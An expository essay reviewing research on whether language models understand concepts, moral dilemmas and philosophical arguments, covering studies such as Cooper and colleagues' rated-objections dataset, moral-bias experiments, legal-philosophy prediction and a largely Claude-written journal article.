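The paper gives 0.55 for classification because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this inflates the numbers. It then halves the figures in all three columns, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only those for classification. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples and failed about two in five of the other tasks.

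Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked in a separate query whether each one fitted. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, did so 2 per cent of the time or less. This is the most interesting result in the paper because it doesn't depend on an outside marker's opinion. It suggests that much of the incoherence came from answering without reasoning first.

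### Missing human scores and older models

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept clearly can use it, but they did not give the tasks to a human control group. They offer only examples of mistakes that people supposedly wouldn't make. The LessWrong post points out that students often memorise definitions for exams without understanding them. A teacher who suspected this would also ask for an example, so a definition alone is a poor test of understanding even for people.

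The researchers added up to four classification questions to the keystone and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more questions without a mistake. The share that did so rose only from 19 to 40 per cent. But this is a demanding standard, since a model with an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would meet it about 20 per cent of the time.

Some of the tasks are also doubtful. For the psychological biases, models had to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" showed a given bias, and their answers were scored against the majority judgement of three psychologists. A model that disagrees with the psychologists about whether a stranger is catastrophising may still understand the word. One game-theory prompt asked for a symmetric game in which every payoff is different. This is impossible as worded, because two players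 who choose the same strategy in a symmetric game receive the same payoff.

People can also explain a method but fail to carry it out. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes two models that flawlessly explained how to compare decimals but could not compare them reliably. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, used the comparison it had got wrong as a worked example in its explanation, and there correctly put 9.90 above 9.11. The paper attributes this to separate pathways for explaining and executing. That would fit Beckmann and Queloz's picture of models as a mix of parallel mechanisms, and it means that a good explanation is weak evidence of a good method.

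The potemkin study tested models from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. The closest recent comparison is *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about people whose circumstances limit what they can do. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for understanding of the situation and, separately, for reasoning about what the situation permitted. Every model scored lower on reasoning, by 24 per cent on average. The drop was between 28 and 37 per cent for the four weakest models but only 5 per cent for the strongest, GPT-6.1-sol, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for reasoning. Reasoning about what someone can do may be harder than describing their situation, for people too. Still, the pattern suggests that the potemkin study's rates would greatly overstate the problem in the best current models.

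### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

It is harder to show that a model has misapplied a moral concept, because people disagree about the right verdict. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the wording of a question, which should not affect the verdict under any moral theory.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set self-interest against the greater good, the models were more altruistic than people. When it set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing, a tendency known as omission bias, and did so more strongly than people. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a second study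 with 490 people, which found the same bias. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in practice, while the human participants did not.

Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague is stealing painkillers. "Should she report him?" and "Should she keep quiet?" present the same choice. A model with only an omission bias would answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, consistently advising her to keep quiet. A model with a bias towards "no" might give that answer to both, so its advice would depend on how the question was worded.

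Omission bias may not be a mistake, since many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but no moral theory supports giving opposite advice on equivalent questions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted when the researchers used more realistic dilemmas, and that people again showed neither.

Sensitivity to wording can also make a model look less competent than it is. RIET Lab asked twelve frontier models to apply a moral principle to a situation, and they scored poorly. Its follow-up experiments suggested that much of the poor performance was due to the output format and the framing of the task rather than an inability to reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand how the question is worded. Comparisons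 with people can likewise understate a model's ability if the people receive instructions and practice trials while the model receives only the question.

### Verdicts that stay the same when they should change

A model that answered "no" to every moral question would pass any test of whether its answers stay the same when irrelevant details change. Researchers therefore also need to test whether a model's answers change when a relevant detail does, using cases in which most of the text stays the same.

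A woman could conceive a child with her husband's father by secretly having sex with him, or by using sperm he donates through a clinic with the consent of everyone involved. The child is genetically the husband's half-sibling in both cases, but the donation involves no sex, secrecy or betrayal. A model's reason for rejecting the donation is more informative than its verdict, because it might have a reasonable objection, such as the effect on a child who later learns that her grandfather is her biological father. But if the model rejects the donation as incest, it has probably reacted to the family relationships in the text and missed what makes the two cases different.

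### Haas and colleagues' proposal

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) includes a similar case, in which artificial insemination complicates a family's relationships. The paper distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by repeating advice from a newspaper's ethics column. Competence matters because it is better evidence of how the model will behave in cases no columnist has discussed.

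The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning or reproducing somebody else's reasoning. A model has read the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so its good answer to a familiar one could be an imitation of that commentary. Test cases should therefore be unlikely to appear in the training text. Sperm donation from father to son is a useful case because people have written little about it but a great deal about incest, and a superficial model could wrongly apply what it has read about incest.

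A new test case has to change which reasons apply, not just the wording. A trolley problem with trams and new names is unseen in the same sense as the held-out sums in modular addition, but a model could match it to the original. A test also loses much of its value once researchers publish it, because later models may train on it.

The second difficulty Haas and colleagues identify is that moral verdicts depend on many details at once. The university news site UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author Joshua May, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. The lie is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose substituting many details into the same case, some relevant and some not, and repeating each version in different formats. They cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical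 questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open response.

The tester should also avoid pointing out the detail that matters. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues criticise existing evaluations for relying too much on prepackaged scenarios, whose writers have already picked out what is morally relevant. In ordinary life, a person has to notice the surprise party among many other facts about the week.

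The last difficulty is pluralism, since moral norms differ between cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem: a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. If its verdict changes between two versions of a case, it may have switched moral theories without misunderstanding either one. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by stating a principle and asking only what follows from it.

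May does not believe that current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. But he complains that nobody has adequate tests for it, and without them it is hard to be confident that the best models lack it.

### Altering the experience machine

A test of this kind can also examine whether a model understands a philosophical argument. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. One of his reasons for not plugging in was that we want to do certain things, and not only to have the experience of doing them. Suppose that Ana wants to teach children to read, and consider three versions of the machine:

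| What happens while Ana is in the tank | Does she only seem to teach? | Does she really teach? |
|---|---|---|
| She has the experience of teaching, but there are no children. | Yes | No |
| Her decisions control a robot in a distant school, and real children learn to read from it. | No | Yes |
| The robot teaches real children by itself. Ana feels as if she controls it, but her decisions never reach it. | Yes | No |

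The tester would put each question in a separate conversation, bury the crucial detail in a longer description, and ask whether Nozick's reason applies and why. Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a bias towards either would show up as a contradiction between the two columns. Changing Ana's name or the colour of the tank should not affect the answers. Some philosophy students should also take the test, to check that the cases are as clear as they look.

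If a model passed, gave the right reasons and kept doing so when other activities replaced teaching, it would show that it can say what changes when a detail changes, which is one of the four abilities involved in grasping an argument. This would be good evidence that it tracks what Nozick's reason depends on. It wouldn't show that the model can judge how much the reason matters, since someone who cares only about pleasure could answer every question correctly and still plug in. A strong 2026 model may well pass. The tester would then need less clear-cut cases, such as a robot that follows Ana's decisions only half the time.

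Different wrong answers would point to different faults. If the model answered that Ana only seems to teach through the robot she controls, it would probably be repeating the standard objection because it had recognised the tank. If it got that case right but answered that she really teaches in the third, it would be relying on the presence of real children and overlooking whether Ana does anything. One wrong answer could be a slip, but the same wrong answer across a dozen activities would be strong evidence that the model has only learned Nozick's objection as something people write about tanks.

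## How well models judge objections to philosophical arguments

A model could know exactly which versions of the experience machine Nozick's reason applies to and still be unable to tell a good objection to Nozick from a bad one. The ability to judge objections is hard to test because philosophy has no answer key. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used human ratings as a substitute. They and two colleagues rated 951 objections to arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety, philosophy of mind, politics and other topics. They asked language models to rate the same objections and measured how far the models' ratings were from their own.

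### Objections instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues are interested in what they call conceptual questions. Nobody can look up the answers, and there is no agreed method for finding them, but people can still make progress by considering arguments. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question, while whether a chemical causes cancer is not. Some subjects, such as voting, involve both kinds. Whether any voting rule can satisfy a given list of conditions is a mathematical question, but whether those conditions express what people mean by a fair election is a conceptual one.

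To mark a model's conclusions, the researchers would first have to settle the philosophical questions themselves. They think experts can agree much more easily about objections, especially objections to a particular text. Suppose Alice argues for utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most good, and Bob replies that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice hasn't dealt with infinity, but almost irrelevant if she has said that she is discussing only finite cases. Experts can agree on this whether or not they think utilitarianism is true.

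The history of philosophy gives this idea some support. Few of its great debates have ended, yet the two sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. But a good judge of objections won't necessarily reach good conclusions. Someone might rate every objection to utilitarianism correctly and still weigh them badly against one another.

### What the experts rated

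The dataset contains 442 positions, which are texts that argue for something. Many come from books, blogs and magazines, and others from philosophy coursework or from language models. Models also wrote 478 of the 951 objections. Six people produced 1,458 ratings between them, and one of the six, Emery Cooper, produced 946. A rating usually took 5 to 15 minutes when the texts were short. Each consists of seven scores from 0 to 1:

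- centrality, or how much the position depends on what the objection attacks;
- strength, or how successfully the objection attacks it;
- correctness, or how far the objection's claims are true;
- clarity;
- dead weight, or how much of the objection does nothing to criticise the position;
- single issue, or how far the objection keeps to one point;
- an overall score.

An objection can be entirely correct and still weaken a position only a little. One position defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly instead of strategically. In the objection, a voter likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think strategically. Four raters gave this objection at least 0.96 for correctness but only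 0.27 to 0.35 overall. Honest voting is just one of the advantages claimed for approval voting, and none of the four rated the objection's centrality above 0.5.

The same example shows an ambiguity in the scores. One rater gave 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave 0.50 and 0.55. The products are 0.32 and 0.28, so the raters disagreed much less about how much the objection damages the argument than about how to split that damage between centrality and strength. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare a model's ratings with an expert's.

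### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that purely descriptive premises can never establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to have found a counterexample, using characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

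The argument is valid. According to the position, premise 1 only describes what an aunt believes and premise 2 only describes whether her beliefs are true, so a moral conclusion follows from two descriptive premises.

The objection that premise 1 already contains an "ought" fails, because the word appears only in a report of whom Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry. Someone who denies that there are any moral obligations can accept that report, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

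A better objection is that premise 2 already contains an "ought". For the conclusion to follow, premise 2 has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a moral principle. Someone who denies all moral obligations has to reject that principle once they learn what she thinks about Bertie. "People ought to keep their promises" is plainly a moral claim, even though it doesn't require anyone to do anything until someone makes a promise. So it wouldn't help a defender of the argument to reply that premise 2 requires nothing until we know what Aunt Dahlia believes.

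Three experts rated both objections. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, made one of its largest mistakes in the dataset on the first:

| Score | Objection to premise 1: experts | Objection to premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | Objection to premise 2: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
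| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The model and the experts agreed that the objection would destroy the argument if it worked, but they disagreed about whether it worked. In its analysis before scoring, the model correctly stated that premise 1 describes what someone believes. This fact defeats the objection, but the model went on to write that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", which it called a well-known fallacy.

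This may be because the objection mentions a well-known fallacy. Philosophers often complain, and often rightly, that an argument has hidden a value judgment in its premises. A model that matched the objection to this familiar type would rate it highly without checking whether premise 1 asserts an obligation. Cooper and colleagues regard the error as fairly typical: the model reaches a wrong verdict without thinking very much. They found that including worked examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these mistakes but not all.

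### How close the models came

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of objections to the same position and checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as Cooper had. If it did, it lost nothing. If it reversed them, it lost the difference between Cooper's two overall scores, and if it rated them equally, it lost half the difference. Ranking the two objections about Aunt Dahlia the wrong way round would therefore cost a full point, while reversing a pair that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43 would cost only 0.02. The researchers averaged these losses over 856 pairs:

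| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings lose half the available points on average, so a model that got every comparison backwards would have an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error is a little under a quarter of that. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers had thought this might not happen, because developers train chatbots to please users and to be cautious about challenging accepted ideas, and either might damage philosophical judgement.

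Ranking two objections is easier than judging how good one of them is. When Cooper and colleagues measured squared error in the overall scores, only a few of the leading models did better than a program that gave every objection the dataset's average score of slightly over 0.3. Squared error penalizes large errors heavily, so this result partly reflects how extreme the models' scores were. Still, a philosopher who asks a chatbot whether a single objection is any good needs an absolute judgement rather than a ranking.

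A second measure allows a comparison between GPT-5 and the human experts. For objections that are reasonably clear, it adds up the differences between two raters' scores as follows:

error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

On the failed objection about Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 overall, by 0.9 on the product of centrality and strength, and by 1.0 on correctness. This gives an error of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73. Caspar Oesterheld differed from Cooper only on correctness, by 0.2, so his error was 0.02. On the 209 objections they both rated, Oesterheld's average error against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other experts also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did.

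The experts also tested how much discussion would reduce their disagreements. Four of them rated the same 52 objections separately, and the other two rated some of these. They then discussed the results in meetings for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. All but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views about an objection's conclusion still largely agreed on its strength. This supports the decision to rate objections, although people who talk for that long may also come to share assumptions. Measured against the final averages, GPT-5's error was 0.169, while the errors in the experts' first ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127.

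### Little gain from longer reasoning

Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of the same or closely related models. In each pair, one used extended reasoning before answering, which developers call thinking, and the other did not. Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 but rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

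This result may differ from the work on syllogisms, where written reasoning removed most of one model's belief bias, because the comparisons were different. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared written reasoning with an immediate answer. Here, the models without thinking could still write an analysis before they gave their scores, as Opus 4 did for Aunt Dahlia, so the comparison is between some reasoning and more of it.

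Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers mainly train thinking on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that the skill does not carry over to conceptual questions. The Aunt Dahlia case shows how that could happen. A simple way to test the objection to premise 1 is to ask whether someone who rejects all moral obligations could accept the premise. A model that never tries this could write at length about smuggled values and still be wrong. Training on equations would teach it to check a solution by substituting it back into the equation, but perhaps not to check a premise by imagining a person who rejects morality.

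The guess is reasonable, but these results can't confirm it. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o3-pro ranked highest, but they differ from the others in many other ways too. Some of the remaining errors may come from models interpreting a vague objection differently from Cooper, which longer reasoning would not necessarily fix. A direct test would be to train a model's reasoning on rated objections and see whether reasoning then helped it judge new ones.

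Other research gives reasons to doubt that more reasoning means better judgement. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests on arguments, includes 7,720 cases in which a model has to assess an argument's quality. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen3-32B used up its token allowance without answering in 76 per cent of them, so its low scores there may have had little to do with its judgement.

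*The Counterexample Game* (2026) tested models on a method that philosophers have used since Plato. Someone proposes a definition, someone else finds a counterexample, and the first person repairs the definition. For example, the Pope is a counterexample to defining a bachelor as an unmarried man, so the definition might become "an unmarried man who is free to marry". People and models handled the task in largely similar ways, even though trained people can disagree about what makes a good counterexample. Further rounds made the definitions longer but not necessarily better.

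### Six raters and a recognisable style

The ratings that the dataset treats as right come from six people. Four are authors of the paper and the other two are colleagues thanked in it, so they may share views about which objections are good. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo because it will become a deaf child is morally like deafening a newborn. The objection relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, and the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find that view intuitive, but philosophers have raised well-known difficulties for it. Raters who had those difficulties in mind would score the objection lower than raters who took it at face value. The six did not always agree on how much weight to give them.

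Experts' standards can also change as they get used to the technology. Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) reports on a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years and had them assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the philosophers came to recognise the formal competence of AI systems, they also defined more sharply what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned what the systems lacked, or they may have raised their standards because the systems had met them. A written rubric like the one Cooper and colleagues used helps guard against the second possibility, because it fixes in advance what each score means.

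Style is a more serious problem. In this dataset the objections that models wrote tend to be weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well just by noticing differences like these. They rated each objection without seeing its source, but could often tell when a model had written it. If someone rewrote all the objections in one style and the models' scores stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the models were responding to the reasoning.

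The researchers also deliberately added to the dataset some objections on which their best model judges disagreed, and others that those judges had wrongly rated highly. This probably makes the models look worse, so GPT-5's error is not an estimate of how often a model would misjudge an ordinary objection in a seminar.

The raters also noticed that a model occasionally made a correct point seemingly "by accident" and then went on in a way that suggested it had not understood the point. This is a good reason to test judgement separately from writing. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that other efforts are under way to measure whether AI systems can produce philosophical research, including a study of AI's philosophical skills from September 2026. *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier, 2026) predicts that such systems will construct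 counterexamples on a very large scale. Someone will then need to find the few that work, and a model that couldn't tell the two objections about Aunt Dahlia apart would be little help.

### A newer model that counted words

Cooper and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Models improved steadily up to GPT-5, so the best models of late 2026 are probably better judges. The dataset may not be able to show how much better, though, because GPT-5's disagreement with the experts was already approaching the experts' disagreement with one another.

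Newer models can still give a sensible score for a poor reason. In an example from *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), an expert and several models scored a 317-word reply to an AI-generated argument. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant's scores were mostly close to the expert's, but it wrote that it had judged the content by whether the reply exceeded 300 words, and had given other categories a neutral score because deeper assessment needed a human reader. Gemini 3 Thinking called the reply too short, although the expert noted that it was above the minimum length. The reply contained no citations, and the expert gave it 1 on this point, while Llama 4 Maverick gave it 4.

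One example can't establish how common such mistakes are, and ChatGPT 5.2 Instant is a fast model, not one of the strongest of 2026. But the example illustrates why agreement with an expert's scores is not enough. A judge that scores objections by their length will often agree with an expert, because people who put more work into an objection tend to write more. It will disagree with the expert about a short but decisive objection, such as the one to Aunt Dahlia's second premise.

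### Knowing a theory and favouring it

Ratings sometimes do depend on a disputed conclusion. For example, if a position rests entirely on a particular answer to Newcomb's problem and an objection simply rejects that answer, a rater has to take a side to score the objection's strength. A 2024 dataset by Oesterheld, Cooper and others addresses this difficulty by including two kinds of question about Newcomb-like problems.

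In the original problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what was predicted and recommends the act with the higher expected payoff. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the opaque box gives an expected $990,000 and taking both gives $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can cause. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque one contains, so this theory recommends taking both.

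The 2024 dataset separates capability questions, which have answers that every expert accepts, from attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree. "What does causal decision theory recommend here?" is a capability question, and "What should you do?" is an attitude question. In Newcomb's problem, a model that answers that causal decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box has misunderstood the theory. Experts disagree, however, about whether a model that understands both causal and evidential decision theory is mistaken to prefer the evidential one.

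Models differed considerably in their attitudes, and those that did better on the capability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. This shouldn't be treated as expert testimony for the theory, because although the more capable models may have found the reasons for it more convincing, they may also have had different training text or different feedback from human raters. The result is more useful as a warning to anyone who tests models. A tester who marked a model down for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem would be measuring which theory it favoured, and might wrongly conclude that it didn't understand the problem.

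### Predicting a judge from a philosophy of law

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on a similar distinction, using United States Supreme Court opinions. Judges often reach opposite verdicts on the same case because they disagree about what law is. A natural lawyer, for example, holds that morality partly determines what the law is, while a legal positivist holds that only social facts do, such as what a legislature has enacted. A model can recognise such a view in an opinion, and work out what follows from it, without sharing it.

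The researchers chose 110 court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with legal training read all 220 opinions and answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each, or marked a question as unclear. On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time. The leading models agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The five questions on which the annotators agreed most were also the five on which the models agreed most with them.

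In the harder task, a model had to predict how a judge would decide a case. It received the facts, the legal question and a profile of the judge's philosophy based on earlier opinions, but not the judge's name. As a control, the researchers also asked for a prediction without any profile. A model then gave the same answer for the judge who wrote the majority opinion and the judge who dissented, so it was bound to be right exactly half the time. These are the results for some of the models, in percentages:

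| Model | Sided with the majority when it had no profile | Correct about majority judges with a profile | Correct about dissenting judges with a profile | Correct overall with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95 | 89 | 53 | 71 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 93 | 80 | 57 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 82 | 49 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95 | 88 | 36 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 92 | 83 | 20 | 52 |
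| Average of all ten | 91 | 83 | 41 | 62 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that leading models have strong potential to apply legal philosophy. The profiles raised accuracy by 12 points on average, and the gain came entirely from the dissenting judges, whose votes the models had predicted correctly only 9 per cent of the time without a profile. But a model might use a profile's fourteen scores to infer whether the judge is liberal or conservative and predict the vote from that alone, without working out what the judge's philosophy implies for the case. A stricter test would use judges whose legal philosophy and politics would lead to different votes.

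The models also tended to side with the majority. Without any profile, they chose the winning side 91 per cent of the time, even though the cases were close enough to divide the Court. They probably remembered many of the outcomes, since people have written a great deal about Supreme Court decisions, but the summaries of the facts may also have contained hints. Memory would explain why even Claude Opus 5 was wrong about half of the dissenting judges when it had their profiles, just as a student asked how a positivist would decide a famous case might give the verdict she remembers. Repeating Zheng and colleagues' test on invented cases, which have no outcome to remember, could separate the effect of memory from that of hints.

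## Philosophy papers written with language models

Predicting a judge's vote from her philosophy of law resembles an older test, in which a model had to answer questions as a particular philosopher would. Philosophers have since had models write whole papers, and a leading journal has knowingly published one.

### The Dennett experiment

In the early 2020s, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and asked the model, nicknamed DigiDan, each question four times. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five short answers to a question, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

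The researchers published the results in 2023. Schwitzgebel (2025) recalls in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, less often than the team had expected. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well as the experts. A third group of 98 ordinary research participants, who only had to say which answer came from a real philosopher, did little better than chance.

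On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. One was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts chose an answer from the model, that some existing robots already have beliefs. Only five, the number expected from guessing, chose Dennett's answer that smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them. The experts had good reasons to choose the model's answer. For most of his career, Dennett held that something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he thought chess computers met this standard. He became more sceptical about AI late in life, but his sceptical writings are a small part of his work.

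Being mistaken for Dennett is poor evidence of understanding him. A program that only retrieved suitable paragraphs from his books might have fooled the blog readers more often than GPT-3 did, and a scholar who understood him thoroughly but wrote in her own style would not have fooled them. Style can identify an author regardless of how good the argument is. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 56 per cent of a set of private peer reviews from the text alone.

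The test also had no follow-up questions. An examiner might have asked whether a chess computer would still have beliefs if someone found an easier way to predict its moves. Someone who grasps Dennett's early view can see why this question is awkward for it. The model also couldn't have been expected to reproduce Dennett's change of mind, since its answers reflected an average of what he had written over several decades. One philosopher suggested to Schwitzgebel that Dennett changed his view by thinking further, and that a model would have to question its own answers to do the same.

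### An article by Goldstein and Claude

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, submitted it as an experiment. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the news site Daily Nous, he compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts.

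The journal knew how Goldstein had produced the article, which comes with a report on his method. The article names him as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments. The editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, explained that the publisher does not allow AI systems as authors, as Svensson (2026) reports in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"). Publication in a peer-reviewed journal is normally good evidence of an article's quality, but Brennan also described this one as an experiment, so he may have accepted it partly for what philosophers could learn from it.

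The thesis is evidence about Goldstein. Finding one requires judging which claims are both defensible and worth defending, and the article can't show whether Claude can do that. The arguments are harder to assign because both contributed to them. The corrections are also hard to assign, because the published article would be the same whoever worked out what was wrong with a draft. Suppose the article had been about Singer's argument, and an early draft had answered the objection that aid seldom reaches the hungry by defending premise 4. If Goldstein replied that the objection was to premise 2, he identified the premise. If he wrote only that the answer didn't work, and Claude found out why, the correction would be evidence about Claude.

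The prose is the best evidence about Claude. Writing a philosophical article involves hundreds of small decisions, such as whether to write "all" or "most", or whether to say an opponent is committed to a claim or merely attracted to it. If Goldstein kept most of Claude's decisions and they were right, Claude must have kept track of the argument fairly well over many pages. But approving a sentence is easier than choosing it, and an author may let through wording he would not have written himself, as Schwitzgebel points out in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026).

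So the article is good evidence that Claude could develop somebody else's thesis under expert supervision, but weak evidence that it could have told a good draft from a bad one. Supervisors shape students' work in similar ways, which is partly why universities also examine students in person. Claude could be examined similarly by giving it the finished article in a new conversation, changing one premise, and asking which replies to objections still work.

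Goldstein's post drew more than 340 comments. Some critics of AI in philosophy complain that models only reword old ideas. Svensson answers that few philosophers have had a wholly new idea, and that much of their work is interpretation and analysis. Her answer is fair, and a paper with no new ideas can still show a good understanding of old ones.

Others found the article wordy, complicated and clumsy, which Svensson thinks is not new in philosophy. This complaint may also bear on understanding. Strohmaier describes reviewing a computer science paper, clearly written by a model, that made too much of trivial details and left important information to the appendices. Long sentences may be only a bad habit, but a writer who can't tell which points an argument depends on is likely to emphasize the wrong ones.

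*What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg 2026) discusses Kyle van Oosterum's principle that a language model may do whatever it would be acceptable to ask a human to do. The principle allows a philosopher to ask for objections to her thesis but not to pass off a model's article as her own. Goldstein did not pass off Claude's work as his own, because he disclosed Claude's part. Still, a student who had written most of an article would expect to be named as an author, and the publisher's rules did not allow Claude to be named as one.

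Within weeks the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the reasons given by Seth Lazar, an associate editor. He says that journals both spread knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. This would be a reason for the ban even if Claude had understood the whole paper.

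### The AI Philosophy Competition

A single article can't show how much depended on Goldstein's skill. The AI Philosophy Competition, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organise with funding from Forethought Research, should allow some comparison. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. A model had to generate most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to report how they had produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Kenny Easwaran, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. The top three prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods.

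A polished essay is no longer much of an achievement in itself. Lazar, quoted in Weinberg (2026), *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, writes that AI systems can produce a "superficially-plausible philosophy paper" at the first attempt. The method reports could be more informative than the essays, because entrants can use them to describe what they threw away. Suppose that one in fifty of a model's essays is excellent. An entrant who generates a hundred has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one excellent essay, but she still has to recognise it. If she picks it out herself, the prize is partly for her judgement. A model that ranked all hundred and put that essay first would have done something much harder than writing a good essay by luck.

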